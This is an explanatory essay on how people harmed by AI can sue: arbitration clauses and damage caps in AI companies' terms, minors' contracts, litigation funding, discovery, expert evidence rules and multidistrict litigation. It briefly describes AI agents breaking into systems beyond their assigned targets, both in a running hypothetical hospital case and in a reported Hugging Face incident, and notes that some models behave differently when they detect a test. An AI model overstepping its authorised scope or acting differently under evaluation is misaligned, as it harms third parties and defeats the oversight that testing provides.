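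Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have no arbitration clause and send disputes to the courts in San Francisco. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, require users to sue in one of two Texas counties, without a jury, and arbitration applies only if that choice of court is unenforceable. Character.AI requires arbitration but lets users opt out by email, according to Terms.Law and ConductAtlas, two websites that analyze companies' terms.

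| Company | Must users arbitrate? | Opt-out | Cap on damages (the greater of) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 30 days, online form | $100 or 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic | No | Not needed | $100 or six months' fees |
| Google (2024 general terms) | No | Not needed | $200 or 12 months' fees |
| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) | Only as a fallback | None | $100 or fees paid |
| Meta (2025 Facebook terms) | No | Not needed | $100 or 12 months' fees |
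| Character.AI | Yes | 30 days, email | $100 or fees paid |

Meta's arbitration terms vary by app. Its terms for WhatsApp, which also offers Meta's AI assistant, require American users to arbitrate disputes unless they opt out within 30 days.

Courts may not enforce the caps in every case. California's Civil Code voids contract terms that excuse a company from its own fraud or willful injury, and in 2025 the state's supreme court applied that rule to a term that limited damages without eliminating them. California courts also refuse to enforce releases from gross negligence, and the caps at Google and SpaceXSI already make an exception for gross negligence. In most states a seller can't use a disclaimer to defeat a products liability claim for bodily injury, which gives families another reason to want judges to treat chatbots as products. A cap is most likely to hold when ordinary carelessness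 costs a user money, such as when a chatbot miscalculates a tax payment.

An indemnity clause can shift the cost of a verdict from a developer to its customer. Anthropic and SpaceXSI require one from every consumer, while OpenAI requires one only from businesses. Suppose the Texas security firm had accepted such a clause, and the hospital won $10 million from the developer. The hospital would keep the money, but the developer could try to recover all $10 million from the firm, and would then have little reason to buy the monitoring system. California courts generally don't let a company use a broadly worded indemnity to cover its own active negligence, so the outcome would depend on how explicit the clause was.

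### AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion

AT&T advertised a phone as free but charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on it. They joined a class action for false advertising, although their contract required individual arbitration. California courts at the time refused to enforce class waivers in standard consumer contracts if customers alleged a scheme to cheat many people out of small sums. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode California's rule. The majority reasoned that class proceedings would make arbitration slower, more formal and riskier for defendants.

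AT&T had promised at least $7,500 to any customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last settlement offer. The majority thought customers might do better under that promise than in a class action. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that AT&T could avoid paying the $7,500 by offering a customer the full $30.22, so no sensible lawyer would take the case.

Judges may still reject an arbitration clause for reasons that would defeat any contract, such as fraud or extreme unfairness. Class waivers matter less to people with serious injuries, who have enough at stake to sue alone and whose claims usually differ too much for a class action. *Concepcion* most hinders claims over small, identical losses. If a developer carelessly leaked the chat histories of ten million users and caused each $50 of harm, the harm would total $500 million, but almost nobody would have a reason to sue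 alone.

### Who can still go to court

A contract generally binds only the people who made it. The Connecticut woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT was not a party to his user agreement, and the victims of the Canadian shooting were not parties to the shooter's. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be in the same position, because a disaster that spread through power grids or hospitals would mainly hurt people who had never used the model.

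A developer might still have a contract with some bystanders. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its arbitration clause covers any claim "arising out of or relating to" its services, so it could argue that the clause applies to a bystander who happened to have a ChatGPT account. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, after a woman died of an allergic reaction following a meal at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex. The company argued that her widower had agreed to arbitrate when he signed up for its streaming service, but dropped the argument after a public outcry. Some courts refuse to read arbitration clauses so broadly, but developers have reason to try the argument if the damages are large enough.

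When a user dies, whether relatives can sue in court depends on the state. In Ohio and usually in California, the dead person's arbitration agreement doesn't bind relatives who bring a wrongful death claim, but in Texas it does. In every state, the estate's separate claim is much more likely to go to arbitration, so one death can lead to two proceedings.

Minors can cancel ("disaffirm") most contracts they make, but a case against Character.AI shows that this may help little at first. In March 2025 the company asked a federal court in Texas to send two children's claims to arbitration. A boy with autism, whose mother is identified in court papers as A.F., had ticked a box accepting its terms at 15. An 11-year-old girl had signed up through a page with a link to the terms near the button. The company argued that its terms left every question to the arbitrator, including whether the arbitration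 clause was enforceable, so an arbitrator had to decide whether the children could cancel. Two federal appeals courts had already accepted this reasoning. The company also argued that the girl couldn't cancel the contract while still benefiting from it, because someone had used her account three weeks after the suit began.

A.F. told a Senate subcommittee that the company had warned her family they would be stuck in appeals for years unless they agreed to arbitrate (*Testimony of A.F.*, 2025). She said the company then refused to take part when the family started an arbitration to void the contract. The warning was realistic because a company can appeal immediately when a judge refuses to order arbitration, and the Supreme Court held in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) that the trial judge must pause the case during that appeal. Plaintiffs who are ordered to arbitrate usually have to finish the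 arbitration before they can appeal.

An arbitrator found that the arbitration clause didn't cover one child's claims, and a magistrate judge then lifted the stay on them in October 2025, ten months after the suit began (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Texas suit, along with Megan Garcia's and others.

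Later rulings have mostly helped companies. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025) describes a December 2025 decision in a suit against a games company. The minor had disaffirmed "all contracts" with the company, and the judge held that an arbitrator must rule on a challenge to the contract as a whole. A lawyer who wants a judge to decide must therefore challenge the specific sentence that gives the arbitrator that power. The law firm Vedder's *Recent decision provides roadmap to compel arbitration of claims asserted by minors* recommends a February 2026 ruling involving Roblox as a guide for companies that want to hold children to arbitration clauses. A child suing OpenAI would more easily get a judge to decide, because OpenAI's terms leave disputes about enforceability to the San Francisco courts.

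Congress created another exception in 2022 with the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act. A person who alleges either can reject an arbitration clause or class waiver, and a judge decides whether the act applies. A.F. alleged that Character.AI's chatbots sexually exploited her son. The act defines assault by physical contact, so a chatbot user would have to allege harassment, which other laws define. Many of those laws concern employers, schools and landlords, and it isn't clear that they would cover messages from software.

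A company outside the contract between a developer and its users may also try to use it. ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft under antitrust law, claiming that a secret cloud-computing deal with OpenAI had inflated their prices. Microsoft invoked the arbitration clause in OpenAI's user terms (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). In September 2026 the judge refused to send the claims to arbitration, though he dismissed the antitrust claim (Dreid, 2026, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The ruling is useful to injured people who sue a developer's investors, cloud providers or component makers, but it may not help them against better drafted terms. OpenAI's current terms extend the damage cap to its suppliers but don't mention suppliers in the arbitration clause, whereas SpaceXSI extends its rules on courts and arbitration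 to sister companies such as SpaceX and X.

### Mass arbitration

Plaintiffs' lawyers can make arbitration clauses expensive for companies by filing thousands of claims at once, because the company usually has to pay most of the fees for each arbitration. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees before arbitrators heard any claims. Amazon dropped its consumer arbitration clause in 2021 after facing about 75,000 demands over its Alexa devices.

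OpenAI's terms now limit this tactic. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Five thousand claimants would form 100 batches, so at DoorDash's rate of about $1,900 per filing, OpenAI would pay about $190,000 instead of $9.5 million. Character.AI uses test cases for the same purpose.

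Judges don't always enforce such limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected Live Nation's arbitration rules for ticket buyers, partly because results in a few test cases could bind customers who had no chance to take part. *Valve Can't Press Pause On Steam Gamers' Arbitrations* (Riley, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a judge in Seattle declined to block hundreds of arbitrations against the games company Valve, finding that the term Valve relied on was probably unenforceable because it was "one-sided and overly harsh." Mass arbitration works for overcharged subscribers but does much less for parents who want a jury to hear how their child died.

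### What a case must be worth

Lawyers for injured people commonly charge a contingency fee of a third of what the client recovers, or 40 percent if the case goes to trial. They also advance the expenses and often absorb them if the client loses. American courts generally don't make the loser pay the winner's lawyers, so a family that sues OpenAI and loses usually won't owe the company's legal fees.

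The arrangement lets people with no money sue, but the lawyer has to invest in the case and may lose money. Suppose the hospital's case would cost a law firm $1 million in staff time and experts, and has a 40 percent chance of winning $10 million. A 40 percent fee would bring the firm $1.6 million on average, a gain of $600,000. With the same costs and odds, the firm would lose money on average on any claim below $6.25 million. Most cases settle before the firm has spent the full amount, so the real threshold is lower. But a developer has little reason to offer much for a claim it knows the other side can't afford to take to trial.

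Experts account for a good part of the cost. The hospital might need one to reconstruct what the agent did, another to explain how a careful developer would have tested it, and an accountant to prove the losses. Many people who know how frontier models are trained work for the developers or own their shares, and a plaintiff has to find someone who doesn't. The New York Times reported spending $10.8 million in 2024 on its generative AI litigation, a copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft that was still far from trial.

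Litigation funding can fill part of the gap. An outside investor pays some of the costs in return for a share of any recovery, and gets nothing if the plaintiff loses. This funding is expensive. Suppose a plaintiff accepts $2 million and agrees to repay $5 million from any recovery. From a $10 million award, the lawyer takes a third, or $3.33 million, the funder takes $5 million, and the plaintiff keeps $1.67 million. If the developer offers $7 million to settle, the lawyer and the funder would take all of it, so the plaintiff has a strong reason to reject an offer that most people would think fair. Rejecting it may help deterrence, but it is bad for a family that needs the money.

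Funders can also have their own motives. The investor Peter Thiel secretly spent about $10 million on the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against Gawker, a website that had published an article about Thiel's sexuality. The jury awarded $140 million in 2016, and Gawker went bankrupt. An AI developer's rival could fund suits against it in the same way, and many courts wouldn't require anyone to disclose the funding. People who like tort law because it keeps power out of officials' hands should probably want funders to identify themselves.

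### Why repeat players win

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter compared people who go to court once with organizations that go there often, which he called repeat players. Repeat players can write the contract before a dispute arises, as AI companies do, and their lawyers already know the subject. Most importantly, they can care more about the rule a case produces than about the money at stake.

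Suppose one ruling on whether a developer owes hospitals a duty of care will decide 20 claims of $10 million each. Extra legal work that raises the developer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth $20 million to the developer, but the same improvement is worth only $1 million to the first hospital to sue. The developer can also settle the strongest claims quietly and fight the weakest to judgment, so that over time most precedents favor it. Garcia's settlement fits this pattern, since no appeals court will now review the order that treated the chatbot app her son used as a product. But the settlement also kept Character Technologies from seeking a reversal.

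Injured people can hire a law firm that is itself a repeat player, one that has brought the same kind of case many times and learned which documents to ask for and which arguments work. Galanter thought this made up only part of the difference, because lawyers owe their loyalty to their current client. A developer can lose one case to get a better rule for the next, but a lawyer representing a hospital must not sacrifice its case to help future plaintiffs.

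### Evidence that only the developer has

Matthew and Maria Raine could read their son's conversations with ChatGPT because they had his phone. The hospital could examine its own damaged servers, but not the instructions the agent had received or the steps it had considered. The developer would hold those logs, along with its safety evaluations, training records, and any internal warnings. Under SpaceXSI's terms, conversations that a user asks to delete may be gone within 30 days, and a company has no duty to keep records for a lawsuit until it can reasonably expect one. A victim's lawyer should therefore immediately send a written demand to preserve them.

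Judges can force a developer to hand over a great deal of evidence. In the New York Times case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order two months later despite OpenAI's objections about user privacy. A family with one lawyer could ask for the same material but would struggle to analyze it.

Discovery is also hard on plaintiffs. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for documents from Adam's memorial service, including eulogies. A.F. told senators that Character.AI had compelled her son to give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his treatment team's advice. A defendant is entitled to investigate other causes of an injury, but some families will drop a good claim rather than go through discovery.

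The public may never see the documents that lawyers obtain in a lawsuit. In federal court, a judge can issue a protective order to keep trade secrets and other sensitive material private. In large cases, the parties usually agree on a blanket order that lets each side mark its own documents as confidential. The plaintiff's lawyer accepts this because arguing over every page would delay the case. Regulators and other victims then have to ask the judge for access to documents they may not know exist.

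Settlements can keep evidence secret permanently. Suppose the first hospital's lawyers obtain logs that would raise the value of each of the other 19 claims by $500,000. Keeping the logs private is worth $9.5 million to the developer. If it pays the hospital an extra $2 million to keep them secret, both gain at the expense of the other 19 claimants. Such secrecy can also endanger the public. A Georgia family suing General Motors over their daughter's death discovered that the company had changed a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number. They settled on confidential terms in September 2013, and GM began recalling the cars five months later. A compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths linked to the switch.

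Some states limit this secrecy. Florida bars its judges from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and it won't enforce private agreements that conceal one. Texas presumes that court records are open, including some settlements that bear on public safety. Arbitration avoids most of these rules. SpaceXSI's fallback clause would bar both sides from revealing even that an arbitration took place.

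### Who sues anyway

A small group of organizations has handled many of the chatbot cases. Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit, filed three suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021 to sue technology companies, and two with McKool Smith, a large trial firm better known for commercial cases. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center also represented A.F. in Texas. A nonprofit can take a case that a contingency lawyer would reject, because donors pay part of its costs and it wants new rules as well as money. McKool Smith's involvement suggests that at least one commercial firm expects these cases to pay, although two suits are weak evidence.

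Attorneys general don't depend on a fee, and users' arbitration clauses don't bind them. Large injured companies often have the staff, records or money to build a case. Hugging Face had its own records of what OpenAI's agents did when they broke in, and engineers who could investigate. A hospital chain or its insurer can pay for experts out of ordinary revenue. But large companies often buy AI services from the developer they would be suing, under contracts with their own liability caps, and may prefer a discount to a trial.

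### Injuries that no lawyer will take

Someone who loses $300 to an AI-written scam can sue in small claims court, and OpenAI's terms expressly allow it. In California, an individual can claim up to $12,500. The parties generally appear without lawyers, and there is no discovery before the hearing. The victim would therefore have to prove which model wrote the message and that its developer was careless, without seeing the developer's records.

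A statute can make small losses worth pursuing by fixing the damages in advance. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each willfully copied work, and authors don't have to prove what they lost. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over pirated books it had used. No comparable law sets an amount for people harmed by a chatbot's fraud, false accusations of a crime or advice that steers them away from a doctor.

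Lawyers also turn down cases involving serious injuries when the cause is too uncertain. A patient who gets worse after relying on bad medical advice may have consulted several chatbots and websites. A job applicant may never learn that an employer's AI system rejected them. The deadline to sue passes for some of these people before they understand what happened. SpaceXSI's terms give users one year to bring a federal claim and two years and a day to bring a state claim, counted from the event rather than its discovery. The extra day is probably there because Texas voids contract terms that allow less than two years to sue.

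## Can judges and juries assess technical evidence about AI?

A plaintiff who finds a lawyer and obtains the developer's records still has to explain them to people who have never trained a model. In the Ohio hospital's case, the jury would have to decide whether the developer could have built an agent that stayed within its client list and whether a competent evaluation would have revealed the fault before release. It would also have to decide what would have happened if the developer had built that agent or run that evaluation.

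Suppose the hospital argues that the developer should have run the agent 500 times on a practice network. If the agent strays from its targets once in 200 runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 percent. If it strays once in 10,000 runs, the chance is about 5 percent. The hospital has to show that the test would more likely than not have caught the fault, which requires a failure rate above roughly 1 in 720. Perhaps neither side measured the rate before the break-in.

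The hospital has one advantage over people who sue over a plane crash, because its expert can run the software again. With access to the model, the expert could test the agent with and without a target check and count the failures. But this works badly for rare failures. If the check cuts the chance of a break-in from three in a million jobs to one in a million, 10,000 runs of either design would probably produce no break-ins. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result would rule out only rates above about 300 in a million. Jurors who hear "no failures in 10,000 tests" may think they have learned which design is safe. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so the lawyers would argue over how realistic the practice network was.

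### Which experts the jury hears

*Daubert* gave federal judges several factors to consider when assessing an expert's method: whether it can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must also screen testimony from engineers and other technical experts. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires that expert testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and use reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

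A 2023 amendment wrote into the rule that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. Many courts had been treating such questions as matters of weight for the jury to decide (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Suppose the hospital's expert says a target check would have stopped the agent but has tested it on only three networks. Before the amendment, a judge might have admitted the testimony and left the developer's lawyer to raise that on cross-examination. Now the judge must first decide whether three networks are enough.

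Methods for evaluating AI agents are new, and few have known error rates or settled standards. Developers' experts would have the same problem testifying that the remaining risk was tiny. But the hospital has the burden of proof, so its case suffers more if the judge excludes the experts on both sides.

### Judge Kuhl's rulings

State courts have their own rules, and California's are more favorable to new claims. In the social media litigation, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, meaning whether the platforms can cause the kinds of harm alleged. Specific causation, a separate question, is whether a platform harmed a particular user.

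In the *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court applied a test from *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012). A judge must exclude speculation and opinions that the expert's material doesn't support, but must not choose between competing experts. Kuhl relied heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. The trial judge had excluded the son's experts because no study tied the exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, partly because otherwise the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" would lose because the research hadn't been done yet. The hospital could make the same argument, since probably nobody has published a study of how this agent behaves.

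The companies also objected that the experts couldn't separate the effect of design features from that of other people's posts, for which Section 230 rules out liability. Kuhl answered that an expert on general causation doesn't have to show that posts are harmless. She left jurors to separate the causes, as they already do when a fired employee blames her depression on her employer and the employer blames her divorce.

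Judge Kuhl let ten of the plaintiffs' eleven experts testify. She excluded a Danish psychotherapist who had offered no methodology and done no research, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025). She also struck one psychologist's opinion that the companies "knew or should have known" about children's vulnerability, and barred all the experts from discussing the companies' intentions, according to *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (Mekelburg, 2025). An AI expert in her court could probably testify about the results of a safety test but not about how the developer's executives intended to respond to them.

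Six weeks later Kuhl refused to end K.G.M.'s case before trial. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), she agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex" but concluded that a jury had to resolve them. Jurors in these cases can also hear the companies' explanations for the harm. In April 2026 Kuhl allowed evidence of other causes, such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026).

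California's *Sargon* test still keeps some experts out. *Experts Connecting Metal In Baby Food To ASD/ADHD Out In California Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a judge excluded two experts who blamed heavy metals in baby food for a boy's neurological injuries. One failed the test, and the other had relied on the first one's findings.

Kuhl also asked whether users could testify, without an expert, that social media had distressed them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress*. Meta's lawyer later said that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury. A parent in a chatbot case can describe how a child changed, but only someone with technical knowledge can say whether different training would have changed the chatbot's answers.

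### When the evidence comes from an AI system

The hospital might use an AI system to read a million lines of the agent's logs and find when the agent left the client list. If an expert relies on that analysis, Rule 702 applies, and the expert has to defend the tool's reliability. If a clerk types the question and prints the answer, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies.

The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's conditions to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage. Others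 feared that the cost of technical experts would favor rich litigants, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

In May 2026 the committee declined to move the proposal forward and rewrote it. The new draft covers only AI and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have had access to the system. A developer that wanted to offer its own model's analysis of the break-in might therefore have to let outsiders test that model.

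The draft's prospects are poor. At an October meeting in Boston, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI output from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by November 3 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

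Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead widen the definition of hearsay. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin argues that its exceptions would help judges sort good AI evidence from bad (summary reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). His approach would matter if an engineer asked the agent why it had attacked the hospital and wanted to repeat its answer to the jury. A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, and no lawyer can cross-examine it under oath.

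### How well judges and jurors do

*The American Jury* (1966), the classic study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, compared jury verdicts with how the trial judges said they would have decided the same cases. In about 4,000 civil trials, judge and jury agreed on liability 78 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the jury favored the plaintiff only slightly more often than the defendant. Juries awarded about 20 percent more money than judges would have. In the criminal trials, judges and juries disagreed no more often when the judge thought the evidence was hard to follow.

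*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), by Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues, partly repeated the study with more than 300 criminal trials from 2000 and 2001. It found essentially the same rate of agreement and little sign that complex evidence caused the disagreements. Neither study covered anything like an AI model. Agreement also proves little about competence if the judge and jury both misunderstood the evidence.

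Medical malpractice is a better test because independent physicians can review the file. In *Doctors & Juries* (2007), Philip Peters gathered studies that compared these physicians' opinions with verdicts. Doctors won 80 to 90 percent of trials with weak evidence of negligence, about 70 percent of toss-ups, and half of those with strong evidence. Jurors evidently responded to the quality of the medical evidence, and their errors mostly favored the defendant. An AI developer with well-credentialed experts could have some of the same advantage. The comparison is imperfect because juries see only the cases that didn't settle.

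Judges do not necessarily understand the concepts they use to screen expert testimony. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), a survey of 400 state trial judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, found that nearly all supported the screening role that *Daubert* describes. But only about 6 percent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only about 4 percent clearly understood error rates. The judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance. The survey is 25 years old, and many judges have had more training since, but they would still need to understand error rates to assess an argument about 500 test runs.

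### Judging a precaution after the accident

Hindsight bias is a harder problem because more statistical training wouldn't necessarily fix it. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. The instructions made the precaution worthwhile only if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Of the volunteers who considered the question as a planning decision, 24 percent chose the precaution. Of those who acted as jurors after a flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking it, on essentially the same evidence. Warning the jurors about hindsight made no significant difference.

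A small error of this kind could decide the hospital's case. If the monitoring system cost $600,000 a year, leaving it out was reasonable, because it would have prevented only $400,000 of expected harm a year. But a juror who knows the break-in happened might estimate the yearly chance of one without monitoring at 8 percent instead of 5. Cutting that chance to 1 percent would then appear to prevent $700,000 of expected harm, and the developer would seem negligent.

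Judges are also prone to hindsight bias. Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) and found that learning how an appeal had ended changed which outcome the judges thought had been most likely. Strict liability reduces the problem because nobody has to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost, but hindsight could still inflate estimates of the tiny probabilities used to set Weil's punitive awards.

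Developers can't easily protect themselves by writing down their risk calculations in advance. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) that mock jurors tended to punish companies more severely when the companies had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A developer that calculated a 1 in 100,000 risk and released its model anyway might do worse at trial than one that never calculated the risk.

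### Help that courts rarely use

Federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 and usually make the parties pay. In the 1990s the judge overseeing the national breast implant litigation appointed four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence didn't link silicone implants to connective tissue disease. Few judges appoint experts. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), only about 20 percent had ever appointed one, and many of those had done so only once. Judges worried about interfering with the parties' control of their cases. A judge would also have as much trouble as a plaintiff finding a neutral expert on frontier AI.

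A judge can ask for a tutorial instead. Tutorials are common in patent cases, and in 2018 Judge William Alsup held one on climate science in a suit by Oakland and San Francisco against oil companies. They cost little, but jurors usually don't attend. Judges can also appoint a special master, often a lawyer or retired judge, to handle disputes such as which logs the developer must produce. A Federal Judicial Center study published in 2000 found such appointments in only about 2 of every 1,000 civil cases.

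Written questions can make a jury's reasoning easier to check. The judge asks whether a safer design was feasible, whether its absence caused the loss and what share of fault each company bears, rather than only who wins. If the jury finds that the safer design wouldn't have stopped the agent, the judge can see that the design claim fails, whatever the jurors thought of the developer. Such questions are routine where juries divide fault by percentage. Jurors less often get to ask questions themselves. A 2007 survey by the National Center for State Courts found that judges let them submit written questions for witnesses in about 15 percent of state trials.

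### What an agency's staff could add

Jurors can answer some of the questions in an AI case without technical expertise. For example, they can judge whether it was reasonable to release an agent after an employee had warned that it attacked the wrong targets. They can also recognize a bad excuse that specialists might accept because it is common in their industry. Jurors are harder for companies to influence than officials are.

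An agency is much better suited than a jury to decide whether 500 test runs were enough. It could hire statisticians and engineers, run the tests itself, and ask for more testing before deciding. Jurors mostly hear evidence that the parties chose, and the developer controls much of it. An agency would also usually estimate the risk before an accident, when hindsight can't distort the estimate. But it would have its own biases, because the public blames officials far more often for approving a product that kills people than for delaying a useful one.

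A regulatory agency may struggle to hire AI experts. The standard federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading developers pay experienced researchers many times that. Congress can authorize higher salaries, but without them an agency might depend on the companies' explanations almost as much as a jury does. Generalist judges would also hear appeals of its decisions. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), those judges interpret the agency's statute for themselves, though they still usually defer to its technical findings.

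Courts can also use an agency's work, because federal evidence rules generally allow factual findings from an authorized government investigation in civil cases, unless the opponent shows they are untrustworthy. An investigator's report on the hospital break-in could therefore reach the jury without the hospital paying for the tests. But Congress bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports as evidence in damages suits, to keep crash investigations separate from lawsuits. If Congress created an agency to investigate AI incidents under the same rule, companies might speak to investigators more freely, but the hospital would have to pay for its own reconstruction of what the agent did.

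## Do mass cases put control back in a few hands?

The hospital would pay much less for experts if other victims of the same agent shared the bill. Courts make this possible by bringing similar lawsuits before one judge, which federal courts call multidistrict litigation, or MDL. That judge and a small group of lawyers then control claims that might have gone to hundreds of judges and juries. This gives up some of the spread of power that draws people to tort law when they distrust a licensing agency.

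### How an MDL works

Suppose the agent broke into 20 hospitals in different states, and each hospital sued the developer in its local federal court. Any of the hospitals, or the developer, could ask the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (JPML) to combine the cases for everything before trial. The Chief Justice selects the panel's seven federal judges. Under the 1968 statute quoted in JD Supra's *The Trend Toward MDLs in Products Cases*, the cases must share at least one question of fact. The panel also considers whether a transfer would be convenient and efficient. A hospital can object to the transfer but can't veto it.

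The panel picks the judge, who also receives later cases on the same subject. Most plaintiffs now file directly in that judge's court. They did so in 36,337 of the 37,735 cases that joined MDLs in the year to September 30, 2025, according to the JPML's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407*.

The judge then appoints a few of the plaintiffs' lawyers to lead. The leaders question the developer's employees, hire the main experts and negotiate for everyone, while the other lawyers keep their clients but have little say in strategy. Judges commonly pay the leaders by deducting a percentage from every plaintiff's recovery. If the 20 hospitals recovered $200 million and the deduction was 8 percent, the leaders would share $16 million on top of the fees from their own clients.

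In a mass case, the developer hands over its logs and safety tests once and one judge decides the main legal questions, so each ruling matters more. Suppose each judge has a 30 percent chance of excluding the expert the hospitals need. With 20 separate judges, about 14 of the $10 million claims would survive, and the developer could be nearly certain of facing some of them. With one judge, there is a 70 percent chance that all 20 survive and a 30 percent chance that none do. The developer expects to face $140 million of claims either way, so its average incentive to be careful doesn't change, but one mistaken ruling can now decide whether all 20 claims survive.

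In 2022 the MDL judge in Florida excluded the experts for people who blamed the heartburn drug Zantac for their cancers, which ended thousands of federal cases. A Delaware state judge admitted similar experts in 2024, and that October GSK, one of the drug's makers, agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 state cases. Delaware's supreme court reversed that ruling in 2025.

If the claims survive, the judge and the lawyers choose a few for bellwether trials, whose verdicts help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. These trials are often postponed. Snape, in *MDL wave poised to reshape 2026 casualty landscape*, reports a series of delays in some of the largest proceedings. The Supreme Court held in *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998) that an MDL judge can't keep a transferred case for trial, so the Ohio hospital could insist on a trial in Ohio.

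### Almost nobody goes home

Since 1968, federal courts have handled 1,309,868 cases in MDLs, and the panel has sent 17,678 of them back for trial, or 1.3 percent. The share is low partly because cases filed directly with the MDL judge have no earlier court to return to. Among the 289,636 cases that the panel moved from one court to another, it is about 6 percent. Returns have almost stopped, however, with the panel sending back 57 cases in the year to September 2025 while MDL courts closed 163,817.

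On September 30, 2025, MDLs held 197,118 pending cases, about 46 percent of the 432,923 federal civil cases counted in U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending*. A year earlier, the share was 60 percent. Most of the drop came from the end of the MDL over 3M's military earplugs, the largest in history, which once held more than 390,000 claims. These figures leave out state courts, which hear most tort cases, so they don't show what share of injured Americans end up in an MDL.

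According to JPML's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026), 140 judges were handling 203,915 cases in 162 MDLs on June 30, 2026, but 21 of those MDLs held 94 percent of the cases. One judge in New Jersey had 68,435 cases over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, a third of the total.

### Why few plaintiffs refuse a settlement

A global settlement offers money to everyone in the proceeding. Each plaintiff must usually accept individually, and the company insists on a right to withdraw if too many refuse. In 2007 Merck offered $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx, a painkiller linked to heart attacks, provided that at least 85 percent of the claimants accepted. Lawyers who joined had to recommend the deal to all their eligible clients and, as far as ethics rules allowed, stop representing anyone who turned it down, and nearly everyone accepted.

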